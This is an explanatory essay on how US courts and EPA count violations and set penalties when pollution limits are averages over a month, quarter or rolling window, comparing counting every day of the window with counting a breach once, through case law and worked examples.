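# Counting Breaches of Averaged Safety Limits: Penalties for Single and Repeated Violations

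## Limits set as averages, and what counts as a breach

An averaged limit caps the mean of a quantity over a stated period. For example, a factory's permit might limit a pollutant to 10 kilograms a day, averaged over a month. A day at 12 kilograms is then lawful if lower days in the same month offset it. Such limits are routine in pollution law. A safety threshold for an AI system could take the same form, such as a maximum rate of some failure over a quarter.

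Limits set as averages complicate penalties. The US Clean Water Act, the federal statute on water pollution, sets its maximum civil penalty per day of violation, but a monthly average doesn't belong to any particular day. When a plant exceeds a monthly average limit, someone has to decide whether it has committed one violation or thirty, or whether counting violations is the wrong way to set the penalty.

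### Why regulators average

Part of the reason is practical, since no treatment works runs at a constant output. In its *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010), a handbook for officials who write discharge permits, the US Environmental Protection Agency accepts that production and treatment naturally vary, and that sampling, storing, shipping and analysing the wastewater add more variation to the results. If every reading had to stay at or below the level a good plant achieves on average, that plant would be in breach on a large share of its days. The agency therefore uses statistics to set its limits some way above the long-term average that well-run plants reach with a given technology.

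Limits are also set as averages because sustained discharges can do harm. In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation v. Gwaltney of Smithfield*, Judge Merhige (1985) dealt with a Virginia pork-packing plant that had repeatedly exceeded its permit. He reasoned that a river may absorb one high day without incident, while a substantially lower discharge kept up for a month may do damage. He was guessing at the agency's motives from the permit's two kinds of limit, and he added that a court hearing a citizens' lawsuit should not declare either kind unnecessary. Twelve years later, in *United States v. Smithfield Foods, Inc*, Judge Smith (1997) had a fuller record on the same river. She described daily maximums as protection against acute effects and monthly averages as protection against chronic ones. Her main example was phosphorus, which feeds algae that block light from underwater plants. She found that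 the defendants' discharges over their limits made up about 79% of the phosphorus entering the river across more than five years, most of which a single day's reading would have missed.

The practical reason and the harm reason do not always apply together. EPA sets technology-based limits, the ones its manual explains in these statistical terms, without considering the river that receives the discharge. A plant that exceeds such a limit is running worse than the plants EPA used as its model, but the breach may or may not have harmed the river. A penalty designed to correct bad operation may therefore differ from one designed to charge for damage.

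### Two limits on one pollutant

A monthly average alone would let a plant release most of the month's allowance in an afternoon, while a daily maximum alone would let it discharge just under the maximum all month. US permits therefore usually carry both. eCFR's *Calculating NPDES permit conditions*, the federal regulation as it stood in July 2026, requires permit writers to give a continuously discharging industrial plant a maximum daily and an average monthly limit unless that is impracticable. Public sewage works get weekly and monthly averages instead.

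The Gwaltney permit set daily limits at about twice the monthly average limits. The plant could discharge an average of 228 kilograms of suspended solids a day over a month, and up to 455 kilograms on any one day. The monthly and daily limits were 109 and 219 kilograms for one measure of nitrogen, and 78 and 156 for oil and grease.

A daily maximum of twice the monthly average is common, but no rule fixes the ratio. J. J. Keller, a company that republishes compliance rules, gives the federal standards for certain new pharmaceutical plants. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste will use up as it decays, has a daily maximum of 35 milligrams per litre and a monthly average of 18. For chemical oxygen demand, a related measure, the limits are 228 and 86, a ratio of more than two and a half. For one class of pulp and paper mills, J. J. Keller lists three limits on biochemical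 oxygen demand, which get lower as the averaging period gets longer: 11.4 kilograms per tonne of product on any day, 6.25 as an average over 30 consecutive days, and 3.49 as an average over the year. The annual limit is for mills that do not discharge continuously, which are exempt from the other two.

EPA sets the daily maximum at a level that a plant aiming for the long-term average can meet every day. The monthly average limit is meant to keep the plant aiming for that long-term average, since the plant must offset a day near the maximum with days well below it. If the monthly limit is 10 and the daily maximum is 20, a plant with one day at 20 in a 30-day month must average about 9.65 or less over the other 29 days. A day above 10 is not in itself a violation, and EPA's own example of a compliant plant includes several days above the monthly limit.

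### Fixed and rolling windows

The averaging window is the period over which the regulator takes the mean. For US discharge permits, the eCFR definition uses the calendar month, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) calculates the average as the sum of the daily discharges measured during the month divided by the number of daily discharges measured. The calendar month is a fixed window, so each window starts when the last one ends and no day falls in two. A rolling window moves forward a day at a time and always covers the same number of preceding days, so successive windows overlap.

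The phrase "30 consecutive days", which appears in many of these standards, could mean either a calendar month or any 30-day period. Read literally, it covers 16 June to 15 July as well as June. For sewage works, EPA resolves this ambiguity by recommending that permit writers apply the 30-day standards directly as calendar-month limits.

Whether the averaging window is fixed or rolling can determine whether a plant breaches its limit and how many breaches are counted. Suppose the limit is an average of 10 units a day, and a plant discharges 7 a day in the first half of June, 12 a day from 16 June to 15 July, and 7 a day for the rest of July. Its calendar-month averages are 9.5 for June and 9.4 for July, so it complies with a limit applied by calendar month. Its rolling 30-day average, however, is above 10 on 23 consecutive days, from 4 to 26 July, and peaks at 12. The calendar-month averages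 miss the period of high discharge because it is split between two months. The rolling average detects it, but each high day falls in 30 different windows, so counting every breached window as a separate violation counts one episode 23 times.

The length of the averaging period matters as much as the kind of average. In *United States v. Amoco Oil Co*, Judge Roberts (1984) considered a Missouri refinery's permit that set "daily average" limits without defining the term. The government took it to mean a monthly average. In its example, four weekly samples of 9, 14, 8 and 12 breach a limit of 10 because they average 10.75, even though two of them are under 10. Two of Amoco's people had understood the term to mean a quarterly average, and the only printed space for an average on the company's report form was for the quarter. Roberts thought the government might have the better argument but would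 not decide the question without a trial.

A longer averaging period gives a plant more time to make up for a bad spell, but more days count as part of the breach if it fails to. Suppose the limit is 10 and a plant's monthly averages over a quarter are 11, 9 and 9. The plant breaches a monthly limit once but complies with a quarterly one. If the averages are instead 13, 9 and 9, the plant exceeds the quarterly limit, and the breach includes two months that would have complied with a monthly limit.

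### How a penalty is built

Every penalty scheme needs a unit of violation, which is what the law counts as one violation, such as a day, a period, an event, a tonne or a person affected. The unit need not match the averaging window. Amoco argued that it must, and that a daily penalty could therefore apply only to a daily limit. Courts could then not have fined anyone for exceeding a monthly average. Roberts rejected this argument because he took Congress's phrase "per day of such violation" to mean that a violation could last longer than a day.

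Small changes in wording can alter the count. In 1985 the maximum penalty was $10,000 "per day of such violation", and Merhige read that as a daily cap, regardless of how many pollutants exceeded their limits. By 1997 the statute's wording was "$25,000 per day for each violation", and Smith counted each breached limit separately, so a single calendar day could count as several days of violation.

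The penalty ceiling is the number of violations times the legal maximum for each. Below that ceiling the judge has discretion, but the Clean Water Act requires her to consider the seriousness of the violations, the money the violator gained from them, its history of such violations, its good-faith efforts to comply, the penalty's effect on its finances, and anything else justice may require.

To set an amount per day, Merhige followed EPA's 1984 penalty policy, which did not bind him but which both sides thought a sensible guide. The policy starts with what the firm saved. Gwaltney had delayed spending $159,745 on its biological treatment system for 2.37 years, which was worth about $54,000 at the firm's 13% rate of return. A penalty of only that amount would leave a polluter no worse off than if it had obeyed, so the policy adds a sum for the gravity of the violation. For excess nitrogen,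 Merhige set this sum at $250 a day from November to April, when cold water slows the loss of oxygen, and at $1,000 a day in the warmer months. For fecal bacteria, which he took more seriously, he set it at $4,000. He then added more for each day of delay that Gwaltney could have avoided.

All of these figures were well under the $10,000 he could have imposed. A judge who finds that a counting rule yields too many violations can reduce the penalty for each, but if the rule yields too few, she cannot exceed the maximum for each, however bad the conduct was.

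Repeated breaches raise a penalty in two ways. Further breaches add units, which raises the maximum penalty, and a record of past breaches is a reason to charge more for each unit.

### Three plants

Suppose a permit sets a monthly average limit of 10 and a daily maximum of 20, and three plants measure their discharge every day of a 30-day month. Under the average limit, each plant's daily readings can total up to 300 for the month. Assume the maximum penalty is $25,000 per day of violation, as it was under the Clean Water Act when Smith gave her judgment.

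| Plant | Daily discharge | Total for the month | Average | Days above 20 | Limit breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 on all 30 days | 315 | 10.5 | 0 | Monthly average |
| B | 9.8 on 29 days, 18 on one | 302.2 | 10.07 | 0 | Monthly average |
| C | 21 on ten days, 4 on twenty | 290 | 9.67 | 10 | Daily maximum, ten times |

Plant B resembles a hypothetical plant that Gwaltney's lawyers described to Merhige, which stays at 98% of its average limit for 29 days and reaches 180% on the last. Merhige replied with the example of a plant that runs just under its daily maximum all month, and Plant A is a much milder version of that. Plant C confirms Smith's remark that a plant whose daily limit is double its monthly one can break either limit without breaking the other.

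C's ten violations are easy to count because each happened on a known day. C also put less into the river than the other two did, and if the harm is the kind that builds up slowly, C may well have done the least harm.

Neither plant's breach can be assigned to a particular day. Plant A's running total passes 300 on day 29, but it discharged the same amount that day as on day 1. Plant B's one day at 18 was under the daily maximum, and the month would have been lawful even with that day included if B had held the other 29 days to 9.72 instead of 9.8. The breaches also differ in size. A exceeded its allowance by 15 and B by 2.2, so A's excess is nearly seven times B's, but a rule based only on whether the average exceeded 10 treats them alike.

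Real averages are also less certain than these because they are based on samples. Gwaltney's permit required many of its measurements on only three days a week, and Amoco's required at least one sample a week. If Plant B took four samples in the month, it would report an average of 9.8 if none fell on the high day and 11.85 if one did. The same discharges could therefore comply with the limit or exceed it by nearly a fifth, depending on the sampling days. Merhige accepted that such samples could not prove the true average with certainty, but he presumed a breach because Gwaltney had offered no better figures.

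Regulators and courts have four ways of dealing with a plant like A or B. Every-day counting treats a breached average as a violation on each day of its window, as Merhige ruled in Gwaltney's case. Single counting treats it as one violation, whatever the length of the window. An excess charge sets the penalty in proportion to how far the plant exceeded the limit, without counting violations. Under a pattern trigger, penalties start or rise only after a set number of breaches in a set time.

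## Counting every day of the window as a violation

Under every-day counting, a plant that exceeds its monthly average limit in June has committed thirty violations, even if it discharged almost nothing on some of those days. By 1992, most of the courts that had ruled on the question under the Clean Water Act had accepted this method, partly because of the statute's wording and partly because serious pollution would have been hard to punish under any other count. In the earliest case, the polluter's proposed alternative would have resulted in no penalty.

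### A permit without a daily limit

Amoco's refinery permit set no daily maximum. It set "daily average" limits without defining the term, and the government claimed these were monthly limits. If so, Amoco's own monitoring reports showed a breach in every month from January 1976 to January 1980, and in two later months. Amoco argued that a daily penalty could apply only to a daily limit, which would mean it could exceed its limits for four years and owe nothing. Counting each day of those 51 months once, at the $10,000 a day then in force, gives a maximum penalty of about $15.5 million.

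Roberts pointed out that the penalty clause covers anyone who violates "any permit condition or limitation", which would be odd wording if Congress had meant only daily maximums. Because a permit can measure a violation over a different period from the one the statute uses to set the penalty, he multiplied the daily penalty by the number of days in the month. By the same reasoning, a breached weekly average counts as seven days of violation and a breached quarterly average as 90 to 92.

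He saw that people might object to a penalty for days on which the plant stayed under a daily maximum. He answered that a long excess can harm a river at least as much as a short one. He also stressed that $300,000 was the maximum penalty for a 30-day month and that a court could impose less. His order set no penalty, because the parties still disagreed about what "daily average" meant.

The decision is weaker as a precedent because Roberts was choosing between thirty days of violation and none, and did not have to consider whether a month might count as one day.

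### Gwaltney's 666 days

Gwaltney's permit did contain daily limits, so its lawyers argued that a breached monthly average should count as a single day of violation. In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd*, Chief Judge Winter (1986), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected this argument and upheld the trial judge's count.

The plant had exceeded a monthly average in 22 months. Those months contained 669 days, but both sides agreed that the last violation happened on 15 May 1984, so the trial judge counted only 15 days of that month and reached 653. He added 13 breaches of daily limits in months when the plant had met its monthly averages. This made 666 days, for a maximum penalty of $6.66 million. He imposed a penalty of $1,285,322, about 19% of the maximum.

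The choice of counting rule affected what Gwaltney paid. The environmental groups that sued put the maximum penalty at $8.3 million, as Merhige recorded, while Gwaltney put it at about $980,000. If Gwaltney had been right, the penalty imposed would have exceeded the legal maximum by about $300,000.

Winter began with the wording of the statute. If a breached monthly average counted as one day of violation, he argued, the maximum penalty for it would be $10,000, however long the averaging window. The penalty would then be per violation, although Congress had set it per day. This argument is weaker than it seems, because EPA created monthly average limits after Congress had written the penalty clause, as Winter himself noted. The clause therefore can't show how Congress wanted courts to treat those limits. It does show that penalties are counted by the day, but it leaves open which days a plant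 was in violation.

His comparison of similar polluters is stronger. The permit in the three-plant example sets a monthly average limit of 10 and a daily maximum of 20. Suppose one plant discharges 19.9 on every day of a 30-day month and another discharges 20.1. Both have put about twice the permitted amount into the river, and their totals, 597 and 603, differ by 1%. The plant at 20.1 has broken its daily limit thirty times, so its maximum penalty at the 1986 rate is $300,000. The maximum for the plant at 19.9 is $10,000 if a breached average counts as one violation, and the same $300,000 if it counts as a violation on every day of the month.

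Winter also argued that a judge who has to choose an "appropriate" penalty needs a range wide enough for the worst cases. The later Smithfield litigation suggests how narrow the range could become if each breach of a monthly average counted only once. Smith counted 5,112 days of phosphorus violations. If nearly all of them came from monthly averages, they represent about 168 breaches. At $25,000 each, the maximum penalty would have been about $4.2 million, the same amount she found the firm had saved by not complying. A court could therefore have taken back the savings but added almost nothing for the damage from the phosphorus. By comparison, the maximum penalty for the firm's failure to keep its monitoring records, which she counted as 884 days of violation, was $22.1 million.

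The Supreme Court set aside the Gwaltney judgment in 1987, but on jurisdictional grounds. Gwaltney's last recorded violation came about a month before the environmental groups sued. The Court held that citizens, unlike EPA, cannot sue over violations wholly in the past, and must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing. The trial court reinstated its judgment in 1988, and the appeals court reversed part of it a year later, again on grounds other than the counting rule. The rule still stood, and in 1997 Smith treated it as binding on her.

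### The 1987 amendment

In February 1987, Congress changed "per day of such violation" to "per day for each violation" and raised the maximum penalty to $25,000. The new wording could have undermined the argument that the statute bases penalties on days, not violations, since it mentions both.

Judge Kravitch and two colleagues on another appeals court soon took up the question in *Atlantic States Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* (1990). Tyson had bought a poultry plant in Blountsville, Alabama, with a treatment system that one of its own employees called inadequate. It then violated the plant's permit for 21 months, some before the amendment and some after. Kravitch found the reasoning in Gwaltney's case persuasive under both versions of the clause. The maximum penalty for breaching the average in a 30-day month was therefore $300,000 before the amendment and $750,000 after it.

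The rule greatly increased the penalty Tyson could face. The group suing it alleged 91 breaches of daily limits and 24 of monthly averages. If each breach had counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would have been no more than $2.9 million. The group claimed more than $23 million, and Kravitch neither accepted nor rejected that figure.

She also quoted an EPA policy for settlement negotiations, under which a breached monthly average "should be counted as 30 violations". EPA had issued that policy on 11 February 1986, according to its replacement, the *Interim Clean Water Act Settlement Penalty Policy* (1995). That was a week after the lawyers argued Gwaltney's appeal, which may explain why the judges in that case said they had found no official guidance on the point.

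Under the 1995 policy, the maximum penalty for breaching a limit that covers more than one day still generally includes a separate penalty for each day in the period, "assuming there was a discharge on each day". A plant that closes at weekends would therefore face about 22 days of violation for a breached month instead of 30.

### The plant with one bad day

At $25,000 a day, Plants A and B each face a ceiling of $750,000 for their month. Plant C, with its ten daily breaches, faces $250,000. (The $25,000 is the 1987 figure. EPA's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* now raises such maximums, but the ratios between the plants stay the same.)

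A higher maximum penalty for A than for C is defensible, since A discharged more. Treating B like A is harder to defend, because B had only one high day yet faces the same maximum as a plant that was over the average every day. When Gwaltney's lawyers raised this objection on appeal, Winter replied that the unfairness largely disappears because the figure is only a maximum. A judge could charge a plant like B far less than one that ran just under its daily limit all month, and other things being equal, she should.

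Gwaltney also offered a better example. A plant takes six samples in a month. Five show little or no discharge, but the sixth is so high that it alone pushes the average over the limit. Only one day is known to be bad, yet the maximum penalty still covers all thirty days. Winter admitted that this example was harder to dismiss, because the damage comes from a single event and not from a steady excess. He pointed out that EPA's rules provide for monthly averages only where a plant discharges continuously, so a plant with this pattern might have no monthly limit to breach. Otherwise, he again relied on the judge's discretion.

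Judges have used that discretion. In *Atlantic States Legal Foundation v. Universal Tool & Stamping Co*, an Indiana maker of car jacks had breached monthly averages 53 times and daily limits 413 times. Counting every day of the averaging window brought the total to 1,977 violations. Judge Lee (1992) found that the discharges had done little environmental harm, that the firm had gained about $85,000 by delaying new equipment, and that it had tried in good faith to comply. He set a penalty of less than 2% of the maximum.

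| Firm | Days of violation | Ceiling | Penalty | Penalty as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwaltney | 666 | $6.66 million | $1,285,322 | 19.3% |
| Universal Tool | 1,977 | $25.83 million | $450,000 | 1.7% |
| Smithfield | 6,982 | $174.55 million | $12.6 million | 7.2% |

(Smithfield's total includes 1,063 days of violation for late, false or missing records.)

Universal Tool's penalty would have been lawful under single counting too, because the maximum for its 466 breaches would have been at least $4.66 million even at the older rate of $10,000 each. Universal Tool had argued for single counting, citing Monsanto, a New Jersey decision that had adopted it. Lee thought the New Jersey judge had considered mitigating circumstances when counting violations, although the statute reserves them for the next step, choosing a penalty below the maximum.

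EPA separates the two steps even more sharply. The 1995 policy, like the 1984 policy it implements, adds an amount for gravity to what the firm saved. For each month, staff calculate the gravity amount by adding one to the total of several scores and multiplying the result by $1,000. The scores cover how far the plant exceeded its limits, the harm, the number of limits it broke, and other failings such as missing reports. When staff score the number of breaches, they need not count a breached weekly limit as seven violations. If Plant A's pollutant is an ordinary, non-toxic one, its 5% excess over the monthly average limit scores between 0 and 2. If the plant scores nothing on the other factors, its gravity amount for the month is between $1,000 and $3,000, and the ceiling on its penalty is at least 250 times as high.

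These figures support the courts' reply to Gwaltney, but the reply depends on how a judge uses the ceiling. Smith began with the $4.2 million that Smithfield had saved and worked upwards, so the ceiling of $174.55 million had little influence on her result. Kravitch told the trial court in Tyson's case to begin with the maximum and give reasons for each reduction. Under that method, Plant B's penalty starts at $750,000, and the judge must justify any lower amount. The penalty also can't be reduced to zero. The trial judge had excused Tyson from any penalty because of its good faith, and Kravitch reversed him, holding that a proven violation requires some penalty.

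The reply also fails wherever a law fixes the penalty instead of capping it. Hill Petroleum was a dispute over quarterly averages for lead in petrol. According to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), the court declined to follow the monthly-average cases because they had set a potential maximum penalty, while the penalty in Hill Petroleum was a mandatory sum.

Long averaging windows make the problem worse. Winter's rule applies to any average over more than one day, so a plant that breaches an annual average has committed 365 violations and faces a maximum penalty of $9.125 million at $25,000 a day. A regulator that moves from a monthly to an annual average therefore multiplies the maximum for a single breach by twelve. It then has to trust judges to set the right penalty, because the maximum is the same for a trivial breach as for a year of deliberate pollution.

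### One discharge, two limits

When a pollutant has both a daily and a monthly limit, one discharge can break both, and courts disagree about whether that counts as two violations.

The question did not arise in this form in Gwaltney's case, because Merhige capped the penalty for any one day at $10,000. Once he had counted every day of a month, a breach of a daily limit in the same month added nothing to the penalty. The cap also made it matter whether the 13 daily breaches in other months fell on separate days. Gwaltney's reports did not show when they happened, and there could have been as few as seven days of violation. Merhige presumed 13 separate days, since only Gwaltney had the records that could prove otherwise.

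Kravitch rejected a single cap for each day. If a plant exceeded its monthly averages for two pollutants in a 30-day month, she would count 60 violations. But if every day of the month already counted as a violation for one pollutant, she would not add breaches of that pollutant's daily maximum, because that could mean "two fines for the same illegal act".

Seven years later, Smith did add them. Smithfield's permit had a daily maximum and two kinds of monthly average, one for the concentration of a pollutant in the wastewater and one for the weight discharged per day. The concentration limit prevents a plant from treating its waste poorly when its volume is low, and the weight limit controls the total that reaches the river. She counted all three limits separately. Under her method, a plant that exceeds both monthly averages for one pollutant in a 30-day month has 60 days of violation, even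 if it never exceeds the daily maximum.

Smithfield appealed, arguing that the method double-counted violations. In *United States of America v. Smithfield Foods Incorporated*, Judge Ervin (1999) upheld the method and sent the penalty back to the trial court only to correct an error of about 4% in the calculation of the firm's savings. He relied on the amended wording and agreed with Smith that the daily and monthly limits guard against different kinds of harm. He acknowledged the Tyson decision as contrary authority.

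Soon after Congress amended the statute, EPA (1987) had similarly concluded in guidance that each violation is subject to its own penalty of $25,000 a day in court, or $10,000 a day when the agency imposes the penalty itself.

This disagreement matters mainly for plants that break both limits day after day. Suppose a plant discharges 9.8 on 29 days of a 30-day month and 22 on the remaining day. The high day breaks the daily maximum and also pulls the monthly average up to 10.2. The plant has 30 days of violation and a ceiling of $750,000 under the Tyson rule, and 31 days and a ceiling of $775,000 under the Smithfield rule. The complaint about punishing one act twice is fair here, but the difference is only $25,000. If the plant instead discharges 21 every day, the Tyson rule still gives 30 days, while the Smithfield rule gives 60 and a ceiling of $1.5 million.

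Ervin also argued from incentives. If $25,000 were the most a court could charge for a day, a plant that had already broken one limit would have no reason to respect the others until the next morning. This is a good argument against a single cap for all pollutants, which the Tyson decision also rejected, and it has some force for a single pollutant too. Suppose a plant has used up its monthly allowance by day 20. Under the Tyson rule, it can exceed its daily maximum on each of the last ten days without raising the ceiling on its penalty, whereas under the Smithfield rule each of those days adds $25,000 to the ceiling. A judge applying the Tyson rule could still punish the extra discharges by setting a penalty closer to the ceiling, unless the penalty was already there. The Smithfield rule therefore seems better for plants that discharge heavily, although judges applying it would need to show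 restraint when one accident causes a plant to break several limits together.

### Rolling windows

All of these cases involved fixed windows, so a court could count the days in the month. Because rolling windows overlap, "every day of the window" could mean several things.

Suppose Plant B's limit of 10 applies to a rolling 30-day average, recalculated each day, and that the plant discharges 9.8 on every day except its one day at 18. Any window that contains the high day totals 302.2, above the 300 allowed, and fails. The first such window ends on the high day and the last ends 29 days later, which makes 30 failing averages. Together, these windows cover 59 different days, from 29 days before the high day to 29 days after it. If a court treats each failing average as a separate violation lasting 30 days, it will count 900 days of violation.

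For comparison, Plant A is at 10.5 for 30 days and at 9.8 before and after. A window fails if it contains at least nine of the days at 10.5, and 43 windows do.

| What the court counts | Plant B | Plant B's ceiling | Plant A | Plant A's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing averages | 30 | $750,000 | 43 | $1,075,000 |
| Different days in a failing window | 59 | $1,475,000 | 72 | $1,800,000 |
| All days in all failing windows | 900 | $22.5 million | 1,290 | $32.25 million |

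Courts have accepted that a breached average covers every day of its window and that each violation carries its own daily penalty. Together, these rules produce the figure of 900, which is absurd for one day's discharge that was itself below the daily maximum. The best legal answer is probably Kravitch's principle for overlapping limits, that a court should not fine a firm twice for the same act. Applied to rolling windows, this principle would rule out charging a day again each time it appears in another failing average. Plant B would then be charged for 59 days, the same number as under a cap of one penalty per day, which Merhige applied.

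Even a count of 59 violations is hard to justify. It includes the 29 days before the high discharge, when the plant's rolling average passed each day. Counting every day of a calendar month can also include days before the discharge, but the plant gets only one result for the month, so no day can pass and later become a violation. Counting only failing averages avoids counting those earlier days, because the count starts on the day of the high discharge and stops when that day drops out of the window. This method applies single counting to each window, so it still turns one day's discharge into 30 violations.

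When a breach lasts, the two lower counts are close. If a plant moves from 9.8 to 10.5 and stays there, its rolling average first fails on the ninth day. Over the 365 days starting then, it has 365 failing averages, which cover 394 different days. Adding up the days in every window, repeats included, gives 10,950. Drafters of a rolling limit can rule out the largest figure by stating that no day counts more than once for the same limit, but they also have to specify whether the count begins on the first day of the failing window or on the day the average first failed.

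## Counting a breached average once

Counting a breached average once lowers the maximum penalty for Plants A and B from $750,000 to $25,000 each, because a court can impose no more than the maximum for one violation for each breached average. Plant C's maximum stays at $250,000 because all ten of its breaches were of its daily limit.

The argument for counting a breached average once begins with the old rule that courts read penal laws narrowly and impose a penalty only where the statute's words plainly provide for it. A clause that sets a penalty of $10,000 a day plainly covers one bad day, but a court needs a further step to impose $300,000 for a single figure in a monthly report. Firms also need to know the penalty for a breach before they decide how to run their plants, and a clause that mentions only days leaves them unsure whether a bad month carries one day's penalty or thirty.

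A breached monthly average also can't prove that anything went wrong on every day of the month. If a plant's average for a 30-day month is 10.2 and its limit is 10, perhaps every day was slightly high, or perhaps 29 days were fine and one was not. The average alone is not enough to tell which happened.

This last argument is the strongest one against counting every day, but it also undermines counting only one. A day above 10 does not breach a monthly limit of 10, so even a perfect set of daily readings would not reveal a day of violation. Strictly, the limit was breached for the month but not on any particular day, which is why Amoco thought it should pay nothing. A judge who counts one day of violation also has to assume a day that the readings cannot identify.

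Single counting also results in very light penalties for heavy polluters. The table adds a fourth plant, from Winter's comparison of similar polluters. It discharges 19.9 every day, so it never exceeds its daily maximum of 20.

| Plant | Amount over the month's allowance of 300 | Ceiling, every-day counting | Ceiling, single counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10.5 every day | 15 | $750,000 | $25,000 |
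| B: one day at 18, the rest at 9.8 | 2.2 | $750,000 | $25,000 |
| C: ten days at 21, the rest at 4 | None | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 19.9 every day | 297 | $750,000 | $25,000 |

Plant C discharged less than any of the others, yet under single counting its ceiling is ten times theirs.

### Monsanto's six months

Monsanto discharged treated wastewater from its chemical plant at Bridgeport, New Jersey, into the Delaware River. *Student Public Interest Research Group of New Jersey, Inc. v. Monsanto Co* (1988), published in the Environmental Law Reporter, is Judge VanArtsdalen's opinion on the penalty for its permit violations. Another judge had already found Monsanto liable for 236 violations between 1977 and 1983, and the groups suing it alleged 35 more. At $10,000 per violation, the maximum penalty for all 271 would have been $2.71 million. The groups calculated a maximum of $17.21 million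 by counting every day of each month in which Monsanto had exceeded an average limit as a violation.

VanArtsdalen reduced this figure in two ways. He refused to penalise anything that happened before the lawsuit began, because he read the Supreme Court's decision in Gwaltney's case as directing citizens' suits at continuing violations. Monsanto had also exceeded its average limit for suspended solids in six later months, and he found that each monthly report proved only one violation. He reasoned that a very large discharge on a single day could have caused each month's breach, so the groups had not shown that Monsanto had more likely than not discharged too much every day.

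This gave 24 violations and a ceiling of $240,000. The six months contained 182 days, so counting each breached average as a violation on every day of its month would have raised the total to 200 and the ceiling to $2 million. VanArtsdalen was willing to penalise a breach of the average and a breach of the daily maximum separately, even when both fell on the same date. He objected only to multiplying a breach of the average by the number of days in the month.

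He imposed the full $240,000, the most any firm could have paid for the 24 violations, although he found that Monsanto had tried in good faith to comply and had not broken any limit on purpose. His main reason was the firm's long record of violations before the lawsuit. Monsanto got no reduction for its good faith, whereas Universal Tool's good faith had helped to bring its penalty below 2% of the ceiling.

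The low ceiling could also have left Monsanto with a profit. VanArtsdalen thought that a penalty should take away the firm's gain and add a further amount, as far as the statute allowed. The groups' economist first estimated that Monsanto had gained about $3 million by not installing one treatment unit, then cut this to about $600,000 during the trial. VanArtsdalen found the economist's evidence of little use, but if the lower estimate had been right, a penalty of $240,000 would have recovered only 40% of the gain.

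Lee later complained that the decision let mitigating circumstances affect the count. That seems unfair, since VanArtsdalen's stated reason was lack of proof. VanArtsdalen's opinion is weaker where it places each violation on "the day of the monitored report". The reports were dated the first of the month, and he noted that the one for 1 November 1983 apparently gave October's average. October's violation therefore fell in November, outside the month being averaged.

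The dates may also have distorted VanArtsdalen's count of daily breaches. The reports listed 22 readings above the daily maximum under nine dates, including seven under 1 May 1984. He presumed that Monsanto had taken several samples on the same day, and counted nine violations. If some of the nine dates were only reporting dates, the readings could have come from many more than nine days.

### Hill Petroleum's eight quarters

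Judge Duhe had reached the same count two years earlier under a different statute, and had explained his reasons much more fully. EPA limited the average lead content of the leaded petrol that a refinery, such as Hill Petroleum's, produced in each calendar quarter. The refiner calculated this average by dividing the grams of lead used by the gallons produced. Hill exceeded the limit in eight quarters.

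The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States ex rel. EPA v. Hill Petroleum Co* (1987) records that the government asked for $7.62 million, or $10,000 a day for 762 days. The day count must be a mistake, since eight calendar quarters can't contain more than 736 days. Elsewhere in his ruling, Duhe put the sum at $7.2 million, which is $10,000 a day for eight 90-day quarters. He imposed $80,000 in March 1986 and refused to change it in July.

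At the time, Section 211(d) of the Clean Air Act required a violator to "forfeit and pay" $10,000 for every day a violation continued. A judge could not reduce the sum, although EPA could afterwards. For that reason, Duhe declined to follow the Amoco and Gwaltney decisions.

Duhe adapted the example that Gwaltney's lawyers had used. In his version, a refiner uses little or no lead on 70 days of a quarter and far too much on the other 20. A judge applying the Clean Water Act could count 90 days of violation and still impose a modest penalty, but Duhe would have had to order the refiner to pay $900,000 for the same count.

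The government had a good reply to single counting. Each day's production raises or lowers a quarterly average, so nobody can calculate the average, and no violation is complete, until the quarter ends. A court that assigns the violation to one day is therefore making that day up. Duhe agreed, but answered that ninety days of violation would be made up too, and that he was willing to bend logic far enough to infer at least one. This gave him an option between a $900,000 penalty and no penalty.

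Merhige had dismissed the rule of narrow reading in Gwaltney's case because, in his view, a monthly violation necessarily lasts a month, so the statute's words already covered it. Duhe pointed out that this was itself an interpretation of the statute, which required a penalty for each day of violation but did not relieve the government of proving the number of days.

The government also relied on EPA's guidelines of October 1979, which had put the maximum penalty for a breached quarter at about $900,000. EPA had chosen quarterly averages partly so that refiners would not be in breach whenever their lead use rose briefly. The government argued that, in return, refiners had accepted being penalized for the whole quarter if they breached the average. Duhe saw no evidence that they had agreed to this. He gave the guidelines little weight because Congress had left these penalties to the courts.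 He added that EPA had described the $900,000 as a maximum, which suggested that the agency had overlooked that the penalty was mandatory.

The guidelines still weaken the argument about notice, because a refiner who read them would have known what penalty EPA intended to claim, even if the courts might not award it. Hill's better argument was that an agency doesn't have the power to create a penalty just by announcing it.

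Duhe conceded that $10,000 a quarter, or about $110 a day, was "hardly an effective deterrent". He thought that Congress had also cared about fairness to the industry, and that it could have set a fine of $1 million for a single breached average if deterrence had been its only aim.

Duhe was right that a mandatory penalty makes overcounting dangerous, but it makes undercounting just as dangerous. A refiner that used twice the permitted lead content on every day of a quarter would also have paid $10,000, and no judge could have raised that penalty. If the count was too high, the refiner could ask EPA for a reduction. Duhe doubted that this would help, because refiners had no reason to keep daily figures and EPA might never learn on how many days the lead content had been too high. But EPA could have reduced the penalty for a small excess without daily figures, because the quarterly report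 showed how far the refiner had exceeded the limit.

### The 1990 clause on fuel

Congress changed the penalty for fuel violations in its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, most of which took effect on 15 November 1990, according to the U.S. Code (2011). An EPA regulation of December 1993, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Penalties* (2023), sets out the new rule. A violator owes up to $25,000 for each day of violation, plus whatever it gained or saved. If the standard uses an averaging period of several days, a breach counts as a separate day of violation for every day in that period.

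The first change made the mandatory penalty a maximum, and the second settled how violations are counted. At the 1993 rate, the maximum for a 90-day quarter is now $2.25 million plus the firm's gain. A court can no longer say that the law is unclear or that the refiner had no warning. Because the gain is added separately, a low count could not leave the firm with a profit, as it might have in Monsanto's case.

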